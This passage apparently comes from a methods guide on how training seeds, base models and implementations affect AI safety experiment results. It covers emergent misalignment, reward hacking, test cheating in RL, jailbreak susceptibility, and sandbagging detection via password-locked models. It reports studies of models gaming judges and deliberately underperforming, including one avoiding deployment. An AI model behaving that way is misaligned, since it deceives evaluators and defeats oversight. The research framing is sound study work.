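The paper proposes stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears, but the stopping point also depended on the seed. For each run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved model that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run's stopping point for the second run would have trained 12 steps past the second's.

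On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, early stopping worked with one seed and failed with the other for both Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The paper describes two patterns of learning, one in which a model masters the task before it becomes untruthful and one in which both happen together. Each of these models followed a different pattern with each seed, so the pattern is not a fixed property of the model. Some of the difference between seeds may be evaluation noise, since each stopping point depends on a series of significance tests.

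Run-to-run variation is hard to separate from noise in tests of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the advice at least as well as the other but remained better aligned. The largest alignment gap within such a pair shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, which suggests that much of it had been evaluation noise.

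Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained 54 models, using three seeds for each of 18 LoRA adapter sizes. Misalignment seemed to peak at medium sizes, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Cundy calls the results noisy. More seeds would not have shown whether the peak also appears on other questions.

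Researchers with a limited budget can also spread their runs over many models and datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets but did not repeat the 104 combinations with new seeds. Deception increased fairly consistently across models, which is good evidence of a general tendency because the pattern doesn't depend on any single run. The ranking of individual models is less certain, and the paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out much of the variation between runs.

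The study found no clear link between model size and emergent misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. Noise in each model's score weakens a correlation, so using one run per model could have hidden a real link. But a few very large models account for most of Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation. The two studies also used different tests and models, so their results may not conflict.

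### Behaviours that appear in some runs only

The clearest examples of all-or-nothing outcomes come from research on capabilities. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two shapes are the same. In each of the two set-ups that generalised best, three or four of the five seeds produced models that also did well on unfamiliar kinds of image, while the models from the other seeds did much worse on all three sets of such images. The runs differed only in the order of their training data.

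Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found two clusters of scores in language models trained on artificial tasks. They argue that when a capability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, the share of runs that learn the skill may be rising gradually. An alignment method could likewise make successful runs more common without improving the successful runs.

The evidence on safety behaviours is harder to interpret. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) first fine-tuned a small model to occasionally give 14 kinds of worthless answer. They then trained it on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Judges wrongly accept some of the 14 kinds. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a judge in 12 of 21 runs.

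Differences between runs that look random can have a cause that researchers can measure before training. Lyu and colleagues ran an experiment in which each seed came with a different mix of planted answers and the runs used several judges. They predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting model gave each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product came first in all 12 runs. One judge was exploited with only one of three seeds, and that was the only seed for which the product was high enough.

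In a smaller experiment, they planted the same two kinds of answer in runs with different seeds. In each of the three set-ups, both runs exploited the same flaw first, but in one set-up the two runs had settled on different flaws by the end. Researchers who tested a fix against one run's final behaviour might have fixed the wrong flaw for the other.

The timing of a test can also make runs look more different than they are. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding models that learned to cheat on their tests during reinforcement learning in *SimHack*. For each run, they recorded the onset of cheating, meaning the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. They ran eight training recipes with ten seeds each, then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used one half to predict the median onset in the other. The predictions were off by 24% on average.

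If a typical run starts cheating at step 100, a test at that step will find some models that mostly cheat and others that seem much safer, although all of them may end up cheating. The collapsing self-training runs in the previous section had the same problem. Testing at several points in training can separate runs that fail late from runs that never fail. The ranking of the eight recipes was also uncertain. The median onsets from five runs had a rank correlation of only 0.67 with those from the other five.

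### Which jailbreaks work on which model

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Chang and colleagues carried out the largest study of how susceptibility to jailbreaks varies between runs. They took 25 pretraining datasets, which they call data recipes, and three base models per recipe that differed only in the pretraining seed. They gave each base model the same safety training once with each of two post-training seeds, which made 150 models with a billion weights each. Each model responded to 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

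The researchers tested whether two models were vulnerable to the same prompts by calculating the correlation between the models' failure rates across prompts, corrected for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean the failure rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean one model's failure rates don't help predict the other's.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
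| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

Results on individual prompts are fairly highly correlated even between models with different pretraining data, because some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none. Repeating the safety training on the same base model lowers the correlation very little. Repeating pretraining on the same data causes most of the drop, and changing the data as well lowers it only slightly more.

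Safety behaviour can differ between runs even when the seed is the same. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, and the safety-trained models from the two runs had an average correlation of only 0.844. Small computational differences were apparently enough to produce a base model with different weak points.

The researchers compared 91 attack templates, standard ways of wrapping a harmful request. The most effective template remained the most effective in 67% of cases when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed. If one template beat another by 10 to 20 points, the order reversed 2% of the time with a new post-training seed and 25% of the time with a new pretraining seed. A defence that blocks the most effective attacks on one base model may therefore miss the most effective attacks on another.

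How often a model fails overall is a separate matter from which prompts cause the failures. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the overall failure rate into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The pretraining data has little influence on which jailbreaks work but considerable influence on how many work. The study's intervals are too wide to determine with confidence whether the data or the base model matters more.

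When a single model's overall rate was used to estimate its recipe's average, the standard error was 3.44 points. If the shares above also apply to that figure, the base model contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the post-training seed about 2.1. The recipes' averages differed by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model of each, they got the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Many papers vary only the post-training seed, which is the smallest of these three sources of variation.

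The judge in this study often missed refusals. An audit of its labels lowered the estimated average failure rate from 53% to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, models that shared a base model still agreed more closely. The pattern also held for smaller models and with a different set of safety data. Nobody has repeated the experiment with models much larger than a billion weights, because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data.

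### Testing a method on one base model

When researchers compare two alignment methods on the same base model, some of this variation cancels because both methods start from the same weights. Variation remains if a method works better on some base models than on others. Chang and colleagues gave all their base models the same post-training, so their variance figures don't measure that effect.

Other evidence suggests that the difference can be large. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo3, an open model, saved at different points in pretraining. The same insecure-code training made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer. They also took copies saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion words or word fragments and gave them identical post-training, including a small amount of safety data. The earlier copy resisted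 53% of attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer, compared with 21% for the later copy.

That gap is probably larger than usual, because Wen and colleagues chose one copy with consistently high scores on other tests and one with consistently low scores. But a researcher who had used only one of them could not have known that the same procedure could give such a different result.

Differences between runs may not show up until late in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finished one pretraining run in two ways, with ordinary web text and with safety-related text. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The same preference training then weakened refusals in both, but more slowly in the model that had seen the safety text. The study changed the data on purpose, so it doesn't measure random variation, but it shows that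 two base models can look equally safe after fine-tuning and still respond differently to the next stage of training.

New post-training seeds can't reveal how much a method's benefit varies across base models. Suppose a method reduces harmful answers by 6 points on average, but its benefit has a standard deviation of 5 points across base models. It would then increase harmful answers on about one base model in nine. A researcher who chose one of those models could repeat the fine-tuning twenty times and become very confident that the method is harmful, which would be correct for that model but wrong for most others. A paper that recommends the method to other developers therefore needs results from several base models.

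### What an average can hide

Average scores are a poor guide when a method usually works but occasionally fails badly. Imagine that every model trained with method A gives harmful answers to 8% of requests. With method B, nine models in ten do so for 2% of requests, and the tenth for 40%. Method B has the better average, at 5.8%, although one in ten of its models is five times as harmful as any produced by method A. A researcher who trains five models with method B will see no bad run 59% of the time, and will then report a rate of 2% with almost no variation. (A later section shows how many runs it takes to put a limit on how often bad runs occur.)

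The better method depends on whether the developer can recognise a bad model. If the test reliably detects the problem, the developer can discard the failed run and train again, so method B is the better choice. If the harmful behaviour appears only in situations the test doesn't cover, one in ten developers who use method B will release the bad model without knowing it.

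## Repeated runs when the aim is to elicit a capability

Some safety tests measure the most a model can do, for example how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. Elicitation means prompting or training a model to reach that level. Taking the best of several runs can be the right choice for these tests, because a person who misuses a model may need only one attempt to work. The same practice would mislead a researcher comparing two alignment methods.

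To support a claim that one elicitation method beats another, a researcher must compare the methods' typical results, or their best results from an equal number of attempts.

### Ten attempts against one

Suppose two elicitation methods both have an average score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between attempts. A researcher tries the established method once and the new method ten times, then reports the best score for each. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 6.2 points, above the mean. The new method therefore appears to score about 66% against 60%, although it is no better.

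The false gain grows with the number of attempts:

| Attempts with the new method | Expected lead over one attempt with the old method | Chance that the new method comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 67% |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 83% |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 91% |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 99% |
| 500 | 12.1 points | 99.8% |

Giving both methods the same number of attempts removes this false gain, but the result can still depend on that number. Suppose method A averages 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, while method B averages 57% with a standard deviation of 6. Method A has the higher expected best score if each gets one or two attempts. With three attempts each, B's expected best score is slightly higher (62.1% against 61.7%), and with ten it leads by 3 points. A claim about best scores therefore needs to state the number of attempts.

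An evaluator who wants only the maximum can still overestimate it. If the ten scores differ only because the models differ in skill, the highest score is accurate. But if half of the variance is evaluation noise, the top-scoring model's true score is on average 3.1 points above the mean, not 6.2. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, and retesting the top-scoring model on new prompts corrects it.

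A low maximum is harder to interpret. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

### Password-locked models

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models, called password-locked models, by fine-tuning a capable model to answer well when the prompt contains a certain password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They then tested whether an elicitation method could recover the good answers without the password.

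Researchers often report the share of the gap that a method recovers:

recovery = (elicited score − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, an elicited score of 70% recovers 75% of the gap. This measure becomes very noisy when the gap is small. In one case, the password made a difference of only 5 points, so a 12-point drop in accuracy counted as a recovery of −240%.

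Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, finding errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, worked less reliably. It depended on the locked model sometimes producing a good answer to reward.

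Their plots show the standard error over three seeds, so the standard deviation between single runs is about 1.7 times as large as the error bars. Because the recovered gaps were large, three seeds were enough to show that elicitation often works, but too few to estimate its failure rate.

### The best of 500 noisy copies

Another early method relies heavily on best scores. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' weights to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They expected the noise to disrupt the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. In the main experiments, they tried 100 noise strengths in each of five trials, then divided the best score among these roughly 500 noisy copies by the original model's score.

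When models were prompted to underperform, the best copy scored 1.2 to 10.3 times as high as the original. Models with ordinary prompts sometimes improved too, by up to 14%, as we would expect when comparing the best of 500 scores with a single one. Both groups had the same number of attempts, so the comparison between them is fair. But an evaluator who took any improvement as evidence of sandbagging would have flagged models that were not sandbagging.

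In a more realistic test, a large model read a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It answered 67% of 30 questions correctly, while two noisy copies of it answered all 30 correctly. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, the chance of getting any perfect score in 500 attempts would be less than 1%. So the improvement was probably real, despite the small test and the many attempts.

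Tice and colleagues also found that a single trial beat the best result from ordinary prompts in 82% of cases overall, with rates from 61% to 100% across models. As they sampled more noise patterns at one fixed strength, up to 100, the best score kept rising, so an evaluator who stopped at five would have reported a lower maximum.

The seeds in this study determined the noise added to finished models, so more seeds could not show whether the method also works on models that someone else has locked. Adding noise raised the scores of two password-locked models to about three and five times their original level. But *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tried noise on eleven other password-locked models and recovered at most 3% of the gap. Different noise settings may explain some of the difference in results.

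### Prompt wording and few-shot examples

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to elicit a skill, but it adds a source of variation unrelated to training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this method in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models for a practice game and five for the final, and some of them hid skills behind a password. The blue team had to identify those models.

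In the final, the blue team tried sixteen system prompts (general instructions placed before a conversation), as well as prompts with worked examples. Some, such as Bible verses, were not meant to help. These unrelated prompts often raised the scores of harmless models at least as much as those of models with hidden skills. The prompts that raised scores also differed from one harmless model to another, so the blue team couldn't use one trusted model to learn what a normal improvement looked like.

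In the practice game, telling one model to be "helpful, harmless and honest" improved its score on a hard science test by 10% (*p* < 0.05), but the improvement did not consistently replicate. If sixteen prompts have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will appear significant at this level. The researchers discovered only after the game that the same wording reliably unlocked another model's coding skill. A prompt's effect on one model is therefore weak evidence about its effect on another, even after many repeated runs.

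Few-shot examples (worked examples placed in the prompt) are another source of variation. In early experiments, the red team found that models it had locked using only default prompts improved a lot when given such examples. It then included prompts with two and five examples in the training data for Cedar, a model that hid skills on many tasks. In the final game, Cedar improved less from prompting than some harmless models did. So whether few-shot prompting works can depend on whether the lock's trainer prepared for it. The study does not report how much scores vary with the choice of examples.

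Training worked much better than prompting. The blue team fine-tuned models on one correct demonstration and kept the epoch (pass through the training data) with the largest improvement on the test. This brought out the full performance of every model with a hidden skill. It also raised some harmless models' scores by 10 points, perhaps partly because choosing the epoch by its test score favours lucky results.

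On a hacking test, the password raised the score of a model called Oak by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 36. Fine-tuning can evidently do more than recover the skill hidden behind the password, so the gain from the password is a useful target but not a strict upper limit.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how reliably any technique detects sandbagging. The final game had only two models with hidden skills, both built from the same base model, so a method that revealed the skills in both could still fail often on other models.

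### One recipe, five locked models

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (August 2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King trained each of their locks with five seeds on three base models to measure how much the lock itself varies. Their method, grafting, changes a model's internal activity while it runs but not its weights. They compared the activity with and without the password to find the direction in which the two differ. Then, at one layer of the locked model, they replaced the value along that direction with its average from runs with the password.

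The table shows the recovery for locks made by fine-tuning.

| Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 101% | 100% | 101% | 82% | 100% | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 101% | 98% | 92% | 87% | −2% | 44 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 85% | 2% | 100% | 99% | 52 points |

The five Mistral models had similar scores, 2% to 3% without the password and 83% to 90% with it. But the same elicitation method recovered nearly all of the capability in some models and none in others. If the researchers had trained only three of the five, the average recovery could have been anywhere from 29% to 95%.

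Repeating the same method would not have unlocked the two failures, because no single layer worked in either, but a different method did. Tan and colleagues stored the internal data the model computes when it reads the password, then supplied that data while it answered questions without the password. This recovered the full skill in every lock they tested it on, including the two Mistral failures. (Data from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well.) An evaluator with one suspect model may therefore gain more from trying several methods than from repeating one. To show that a method works in general, a researcher needs several separately trained locks.

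Some failures come from the elicitation procedure instead. Le and colleagues used a version of grafting that automatically selects several layers. In their main comparison, it recovered 98% of the gap on Qwen2.5-14B, with a standard deviation of 1 point over three repeats. In a separate experiment with the same base model and question set, five seeds recovered 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101%. The researchers attribute the low results to the automatic selection, which sometimes picked too few layers. Another attempt with a different selection could help in such cases, but the three repeats in the main comparison showed no sign that one might be needed.

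### The fine-tuning seed

Le and colleagues also compared grafting with fine-tuning on eleven locked models, with three to six repeats per model. The standard deviation of recovery ranged from 0 to 10 points for fine-tuning and from 1 to 5 points for grafting. A simpler version of grafting, which sets the internal value to zero, had standard deviations of up to 43 points.

They conclude that grafting matches fine-tuning on every model, but three repeats can be too few to establish this for an individual model. On Gemma-2-2B, grafting recovered 98% and fine-tuning 90%, with a 95% interval of about ±25 points around the difference. The evidence is much stronger for the average across models. If the eleven models are treated as independent, fine-tuning leads by an average of 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 points in its favour to 2.0 points in favour of grafting.

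None of the main results in these studies isolates the effect of the fine-tuning seed. To measure it, a researcher would fine-tune the same locked model several times on the same demonstrations, changing only the seed. Tan and colleagues retrained the lock instead. Taylor and colleagues report a single improvement for each model and task. The spreads in the other two fine-tuning studies don't separate variation in the lock from variation in the elicitation. The studies also don't report how much the result depends on the choice of demonstration, which could matter a great deal when training uses only one. If a single fine-tuning attempt fails, an evaluator should therefore try a new seed and a new demonstration before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

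## Deciding what to repeat

To repeat an experiment, a researcher keeps some things fixed and lets others vary, and the right choice depends on the claim. Suppose a model trained with a new method is less sycophantic than a model trained with an old one. That result could lead to any of three claims:

| Claim | What it predicts | What must vary |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is safer" | How the same weights will behave on other prompts | Prompts and sampled answers |
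| "This method makes models safer" | How models that nobody has trained yet will behave | Training runs and base models as well |
| "This idea works" | What another team will get when it builds its own version from a description | Implementations as well |

The first claim is about one checkpoint, so a larger test is enough to check it. The second is about the procedure that produced the checkpoint. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, where they call a particular trained model an "artifact".

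A method in this sense is fully specified, down to its code, data and settings. An idea such as "penalise flattery in the reward" leaves open how large the penalty should be and how to detect flattery, so two teams would make different choices. If only one team has tried the idea, its success may depend on choices missing from the description.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose a researcher trains *n* models with one method, gives them all the same *m* prompts, and samples *r* answers to each prompt from each model. The variance of the mean score, which is the square of its standard error, is

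run variance / *n* + prompt variance / *m* + run-by-prompt variance / (*nm*) + sampling variance / (*nmr*).

Run variance arises because some runs produce models that are safer on prompts in general. Prompt variance arises because some prompts draw flattery from nearly every model. Run-by-prompt variance arises when one run's model fails on prompts that another run's model handles well, as happened with jailbreaks when Chang and colleagues changed the pretraining seed. Sampling variance arises because the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt.

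More runs reduce every term except prompt variance, and more prompts reduce every term except run variance. Sampling more answers reduces only the last term.

In the sycophancy example, an answer that is sycophantic 30% of the time has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 2,100 squared percentage points. Suppose this total consists of a run variance of 16 (the square of the 4-point standard deviation used earlier), a prompt variance of 900, a run-by-prompt variance of 200 and a sampling variance of 984.

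| Runs | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

The last three designs all use 10,000 answers, but only the one with ten runs makes the estimate much more precise. In that design, prompt variance accounts for about a third of the remaining variance, and more runs would not reduce it. When two methods are tested on the same prompts, though, any prompt difficulty that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison.

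The formula covers only what the researcher varied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the sampling temperature and the scoring method as fixed choices, whose effects don't shrink with more prompts or answers. It recommends trying other settings and reporting how much the result changes. The judge in the jailbreak study, for example, missed many refusals, and more training runs would not have corrected its labels.

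### Estimating the variances from 30 seeds

To estimate the four variances, a researcher needs a pilot experiment that tests several training runs on the same prompts, using each prompt more than once. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) describes such an experiment, carried out in October 2026 with small game-playing agents. The agents searched a grid for a red ball and could see only the part in front of them. Reveron-Fonseca trained one type of agent with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each trained agent then played the same 64 test maps three more times. The maps correspond to prompts, and the repeated games to sampled answers.

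The calculation, a standard analysis of variance, starts with the smallest source and works up:

1. The three games that one agent plays on one map differ only by evaluation noise. Averaging their variance over all agents and maps gives the noise variance.
2. The next step averages each set of three games, then removes each agent's overall average and each map's overall average. What remains is the seed-by-map variance plus a third of the noise variance, so the researcher subtracts that third.
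3. The variance between the 30 agents' overall averages contains the seed variance, 1/64 of the seed-by-map variance and 1/192 of the noise variance. Subtracting the last two leaves the seed variance. The same reasoning applied to the maps' averages gives the map variance.

The table shows the results for the agents without memory, in squared percentage points. The last column gives each source's contribution to the variance of one agent's score when it plays each map once.

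| Source | Estimated variance | Contribution with 64 maps and one game each |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 32 | 32 |
| Map | 911 | 14.2 |
| Seed by map | 184 | 2.9 |
| Evaluation noise | 1,313 | 20.5 |

The map contribution is the same for every agent on these 64 maps, so it doesn't create differences between seeds. Evaluation noise accounts for 37% of the variation in scores between seeds. The seed variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 7.3, so even with 30 seeds the estimate is only accurate to within a factor of two.

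How much extra evaluations help depends on the score. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in success rate between the two types of agent would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per agent and 36 with three. Extra evaluations would help more with a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that it passed a threshold in two consecutive tests. Three evaluations would halve the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap, from 369 to 183. Replaying the same saved agents changed this verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and evaluation noise made up an estimated 76% of the variance. Counting how many models "became misaligned" also turns a continuous score into a yes/no verdict, so it may have the same weakness.

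Claims about maps outside the test set are harder to support. On the 64 test maps, 21 seeds would be enough to measure the gap between the two types of agent to within 5 points. For maps in general, it would take 178 seeds, because the size of the gap also varied from map to map. Adding maps would work better than adding seeds. Likewise, an alignment researcher who wants to claim that a method works on prompts outside the test set needs more prompts, however many models they train.

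### Six runs on one base model or on six

So far, the formula has treated all runs as independent. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model are not, because they share its peculiarities. Statisticians call this a nested design, with several post-training runs inside each base model. With *b* base models and *k* runs on each, and ignoring evaluation noise, the variance of the mean is

base-model variance / *b* + post-training variance / (*bk*).

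The jailbreak study attributed 32% of the variance in overall failure rates to the base model and 19% to the post-training seed. The next table uses these shares as variances. Its last column converts them to percentage points, assuming the same shares apply to the study's standard error of 3.44 points for a single model.

| Design | Calculation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 32 + 19 | 51 | 3.4 points |
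| Six runs on one base model | 32 + 19/6 | 35.2 | 2.9 points |
| Two runs on each of three base models | 32/3 + 19/6 | 13.8 | 1.8 points |
| One run on each of six base models | 32/6 + 19/6 | 8.5 | 1.4 points |

The last three designs all use six post-training runs. A thousand runs on one base model would still leave a variance of 32, while one run on each of two base models leaves 25.5. The shares are uncertain, but the ranking of the designs doesn't depend on them, because spreading a fixed number of runs over more base models reduces the variance whenever base models differ at all.

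These figures describe base models pretrained on the same data. The pretraining data also affected failure rates in the jailbreak study, so a claim about base models in general needs runs on models pretrained on different data too.

### What pairing cancels

Researchers usually want to know the difference between two methods. If they train one model with each method, starting from separate base models, the variance of the difference is 2 × (32 + 19) = 102. If both methods start from the same base model, that model's general tendency to produce unsafe answers cancels out. The remaining variance is 2 × 19 = 38 from the two post-training runs, plus the variance of the benefit across base models.

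The size of that second part depends on how strongly the two methods' results correlate across base models. If both methods have a base-model variance of 32 and their results have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the benefit is 2 × 32 × (1 − *c*), which is 6.4 for a correlation of 0.9 and 32 for a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the variance of the average gap when a researcher trains six models with each method.

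| Design | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every model on a different base model | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| All six pairs on one base model | 12.7 | 38.3 |
| One pair on each of six base models | 7.4 | 11.7 |

Running one pair on each of six base models is the best design whether the correlation is high or 0.5. Running all six pairs on one base model is better than not pairing if the correlation is high, but much worse if it is 0.5, because all six pairs share that model's unusual response to the method. The variance shares from the jailbreak study don't show which correlation is realistic.

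Models with the same base model share its trained weights. Chang and colleagues also compared models from separate pretraining runs that shared only their starting weights or only their data order. These models' weaknesses were no more alike than those of models that shared neither.

Sellam and colleagues show the benefit of pairing with real models. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their seed, then tested a method for reducing gender bias that continues pretraining on text in which "he", "she" and similar pronouns are randomly swapped. The bias score measures how closely a model's errors about who "he" or "she" refers to track the real share of men and women in 60 occupations.

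Across the 25 base models, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from about 0 to 0.4 afterwards. The ranges overlap, so a researcher who compared a treated copy of one base model with an untreated copy of another could easily have concluded that the method increased bias. When Sellam and colleagues compared each base model with its own treated copy, most improved, and the average reduction was 0.162 (*p* = 0.001, paired test).

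They also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. These could not be paired with the earlier ones, and they scored only 0.064 lower than the models with extra training. The difference was not significant when the analysis allowed for chance in both the pretraining runs and the choice of occupations (*p* = 0.13). Counting only the occupations as random would have given *p* = 0.053. Counting only the runs would have given *p* = 0.005, so a researcher who repeated the training 25 times but ignored how small the test was would have been far too confident.

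### Fresh implementations of the same idea

A method can work on many base models because of details that have little to do with the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter when language models write the code. They gave the models fixed descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier, a program that sorts the rows of a table into categories. Each description stated what every program had to do and which choices were left open. The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks.

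One idea was to give a classifier the products of pairs of columns as extra inputs. Three programs based on this description changed accuracy by +2.16, +0.43 and −1.73 points. With only 231 test rows, the best and worst differed by nine correct answers, so some of the spread may be test noise. The gap was larger on a gesture-recognition task, where two programs for a single idea scored 55.9% and a third scored 17.1%. The third stopped training after 300 iterations, before converging, which the description allowed. It also used different settings, so the early stop may not be the only cause.

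The main comparison used 18 tasks with four ideas each. For every idea, a language model wrote five programs for selection and another twelve as a reference. It did this in two set-ups, one limited to four model calls per program and one with a longer coding session. The researchers scored the five selection programs on one part of the data, chose the idea with the highest average score, and kept that idea's best program. They then compared that program with the same idea's twelve reference programs on a different part of the data.

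| Average gain over the standard classifier | Four model calls | Coding session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 points | 0.80 points |
| Fresh implementations of the same idea | 0.10 points | 0.35 points |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

The selected programs beat the fresh ones even on new data, so their lead was not just luck during selection. Programs that beat others for the same idea on the first part of the data also tended to beat them on the second, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. A developer who only wants a better classifier should keep the selected code. But a researcher who reported that code's gain as the benefit of the idea would have overstated the gain others could expect from following the description.

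A few tasks account for most of the average differences of 0.38 and 0.45 points. The median difference across tasks was about 0.03 points in one set-up and 0.02 in the other. The averages also include penalties for programs that crashed, ran out of time or did not follow the description. When Ning and colleagues kept only programs that ran fully and that a language model judged faithful to the description, the average differences were 0.29 and 0.33 points. Removing the most influential task then reduced them to 0.08 and 0.01.

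The study tested whether the way researchers combine several programs' scores leads them to better ideas. It compared the average score of five programs with the score of a single program, and the best of three scores with the average of three. None of the four main tests found a clear difference (*p* ≥ 0.56 after correction for multiple tests). The study used only 18 tasks, and many gave the same result under both rules, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

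Rerunning each program with new seeds would have revealed little of the variation between programs. The standard deviation between programs was 1.2 points in one setup and 1.0 in the other, compared with about 0.5 points between seeds in both. Nearly four in five programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds.

The models trained in the study were small classifiers, and language models only wrote and checked the programs. The figures therefore don't measure how much implementations of an alignment idea vary. Results can also vary much more with the seed for fine-tuned language models than they did for these classifiers.

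### Dividing a budget between implementations and seeds

If a researcher trains each of *J* implementations with *K* seeds, the variance of the idea's mean score is

implementation variance / *J* + seed variance / (*JK*).

This is the same formula as for base models and post-training runs. For a fixed budget, the number of seeds per implementation that minimises the variance is

*K* = (seed standard deviation / implementation standard deviation) × √(cost of an implementation / cost of a seed).

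Running more seeds per implementation makes sense when results vary a lot between seeds or new implementations take a long time to produce. In the set-up with four model calls, writing and checking an implementation took 2.6 times as long as training and testing it with one seed. The formula gives (0.46 / 1.17) × √2.6 ≈ 0.6, so one seed per implementation is best. Two seeds would be better only if an implementation took more than about 13 times as long as a seed. In the other set-up, that threshold was 9.5 times, and the actual ratio was 3.7.

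The researchers used 12 programs with three seeds each as their reference. In the first set-up, they could have run 18 programs with one seed each in the same computing time, which would have cut the estimated variance by about a quarter.

The rule also helps decide *K*, the number of post-training runs to do on each base model. With variances of 32 and 19, the best *K* is √(19/32) × √(cost of a base model / cost of a post-training run). If a researcher has to pretrain each base model at 100 times the cost of a post-training run, *K* is about eight. If suitable base models are free to download, it is better to do one run on each of as many base models as the budget allows.

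## Calculating the number of runs

Once a researcher has decided what to repeat, a power analysis gives the number of repeats. It takes four inputs: the smallest improvement worth detecting, the run-to-run standard deviation, the false-positive rate the researcher will accept, and the desired power. The arithmetic is simple, but the main difficulty is the standard deviation, because researchers usually estimate it from very few runs.

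### Deriving the formula

Suppose a researcher trains *n* models with each of two methods, and scores vary between runs with the same standard deviation σ for both. Each method's average score has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

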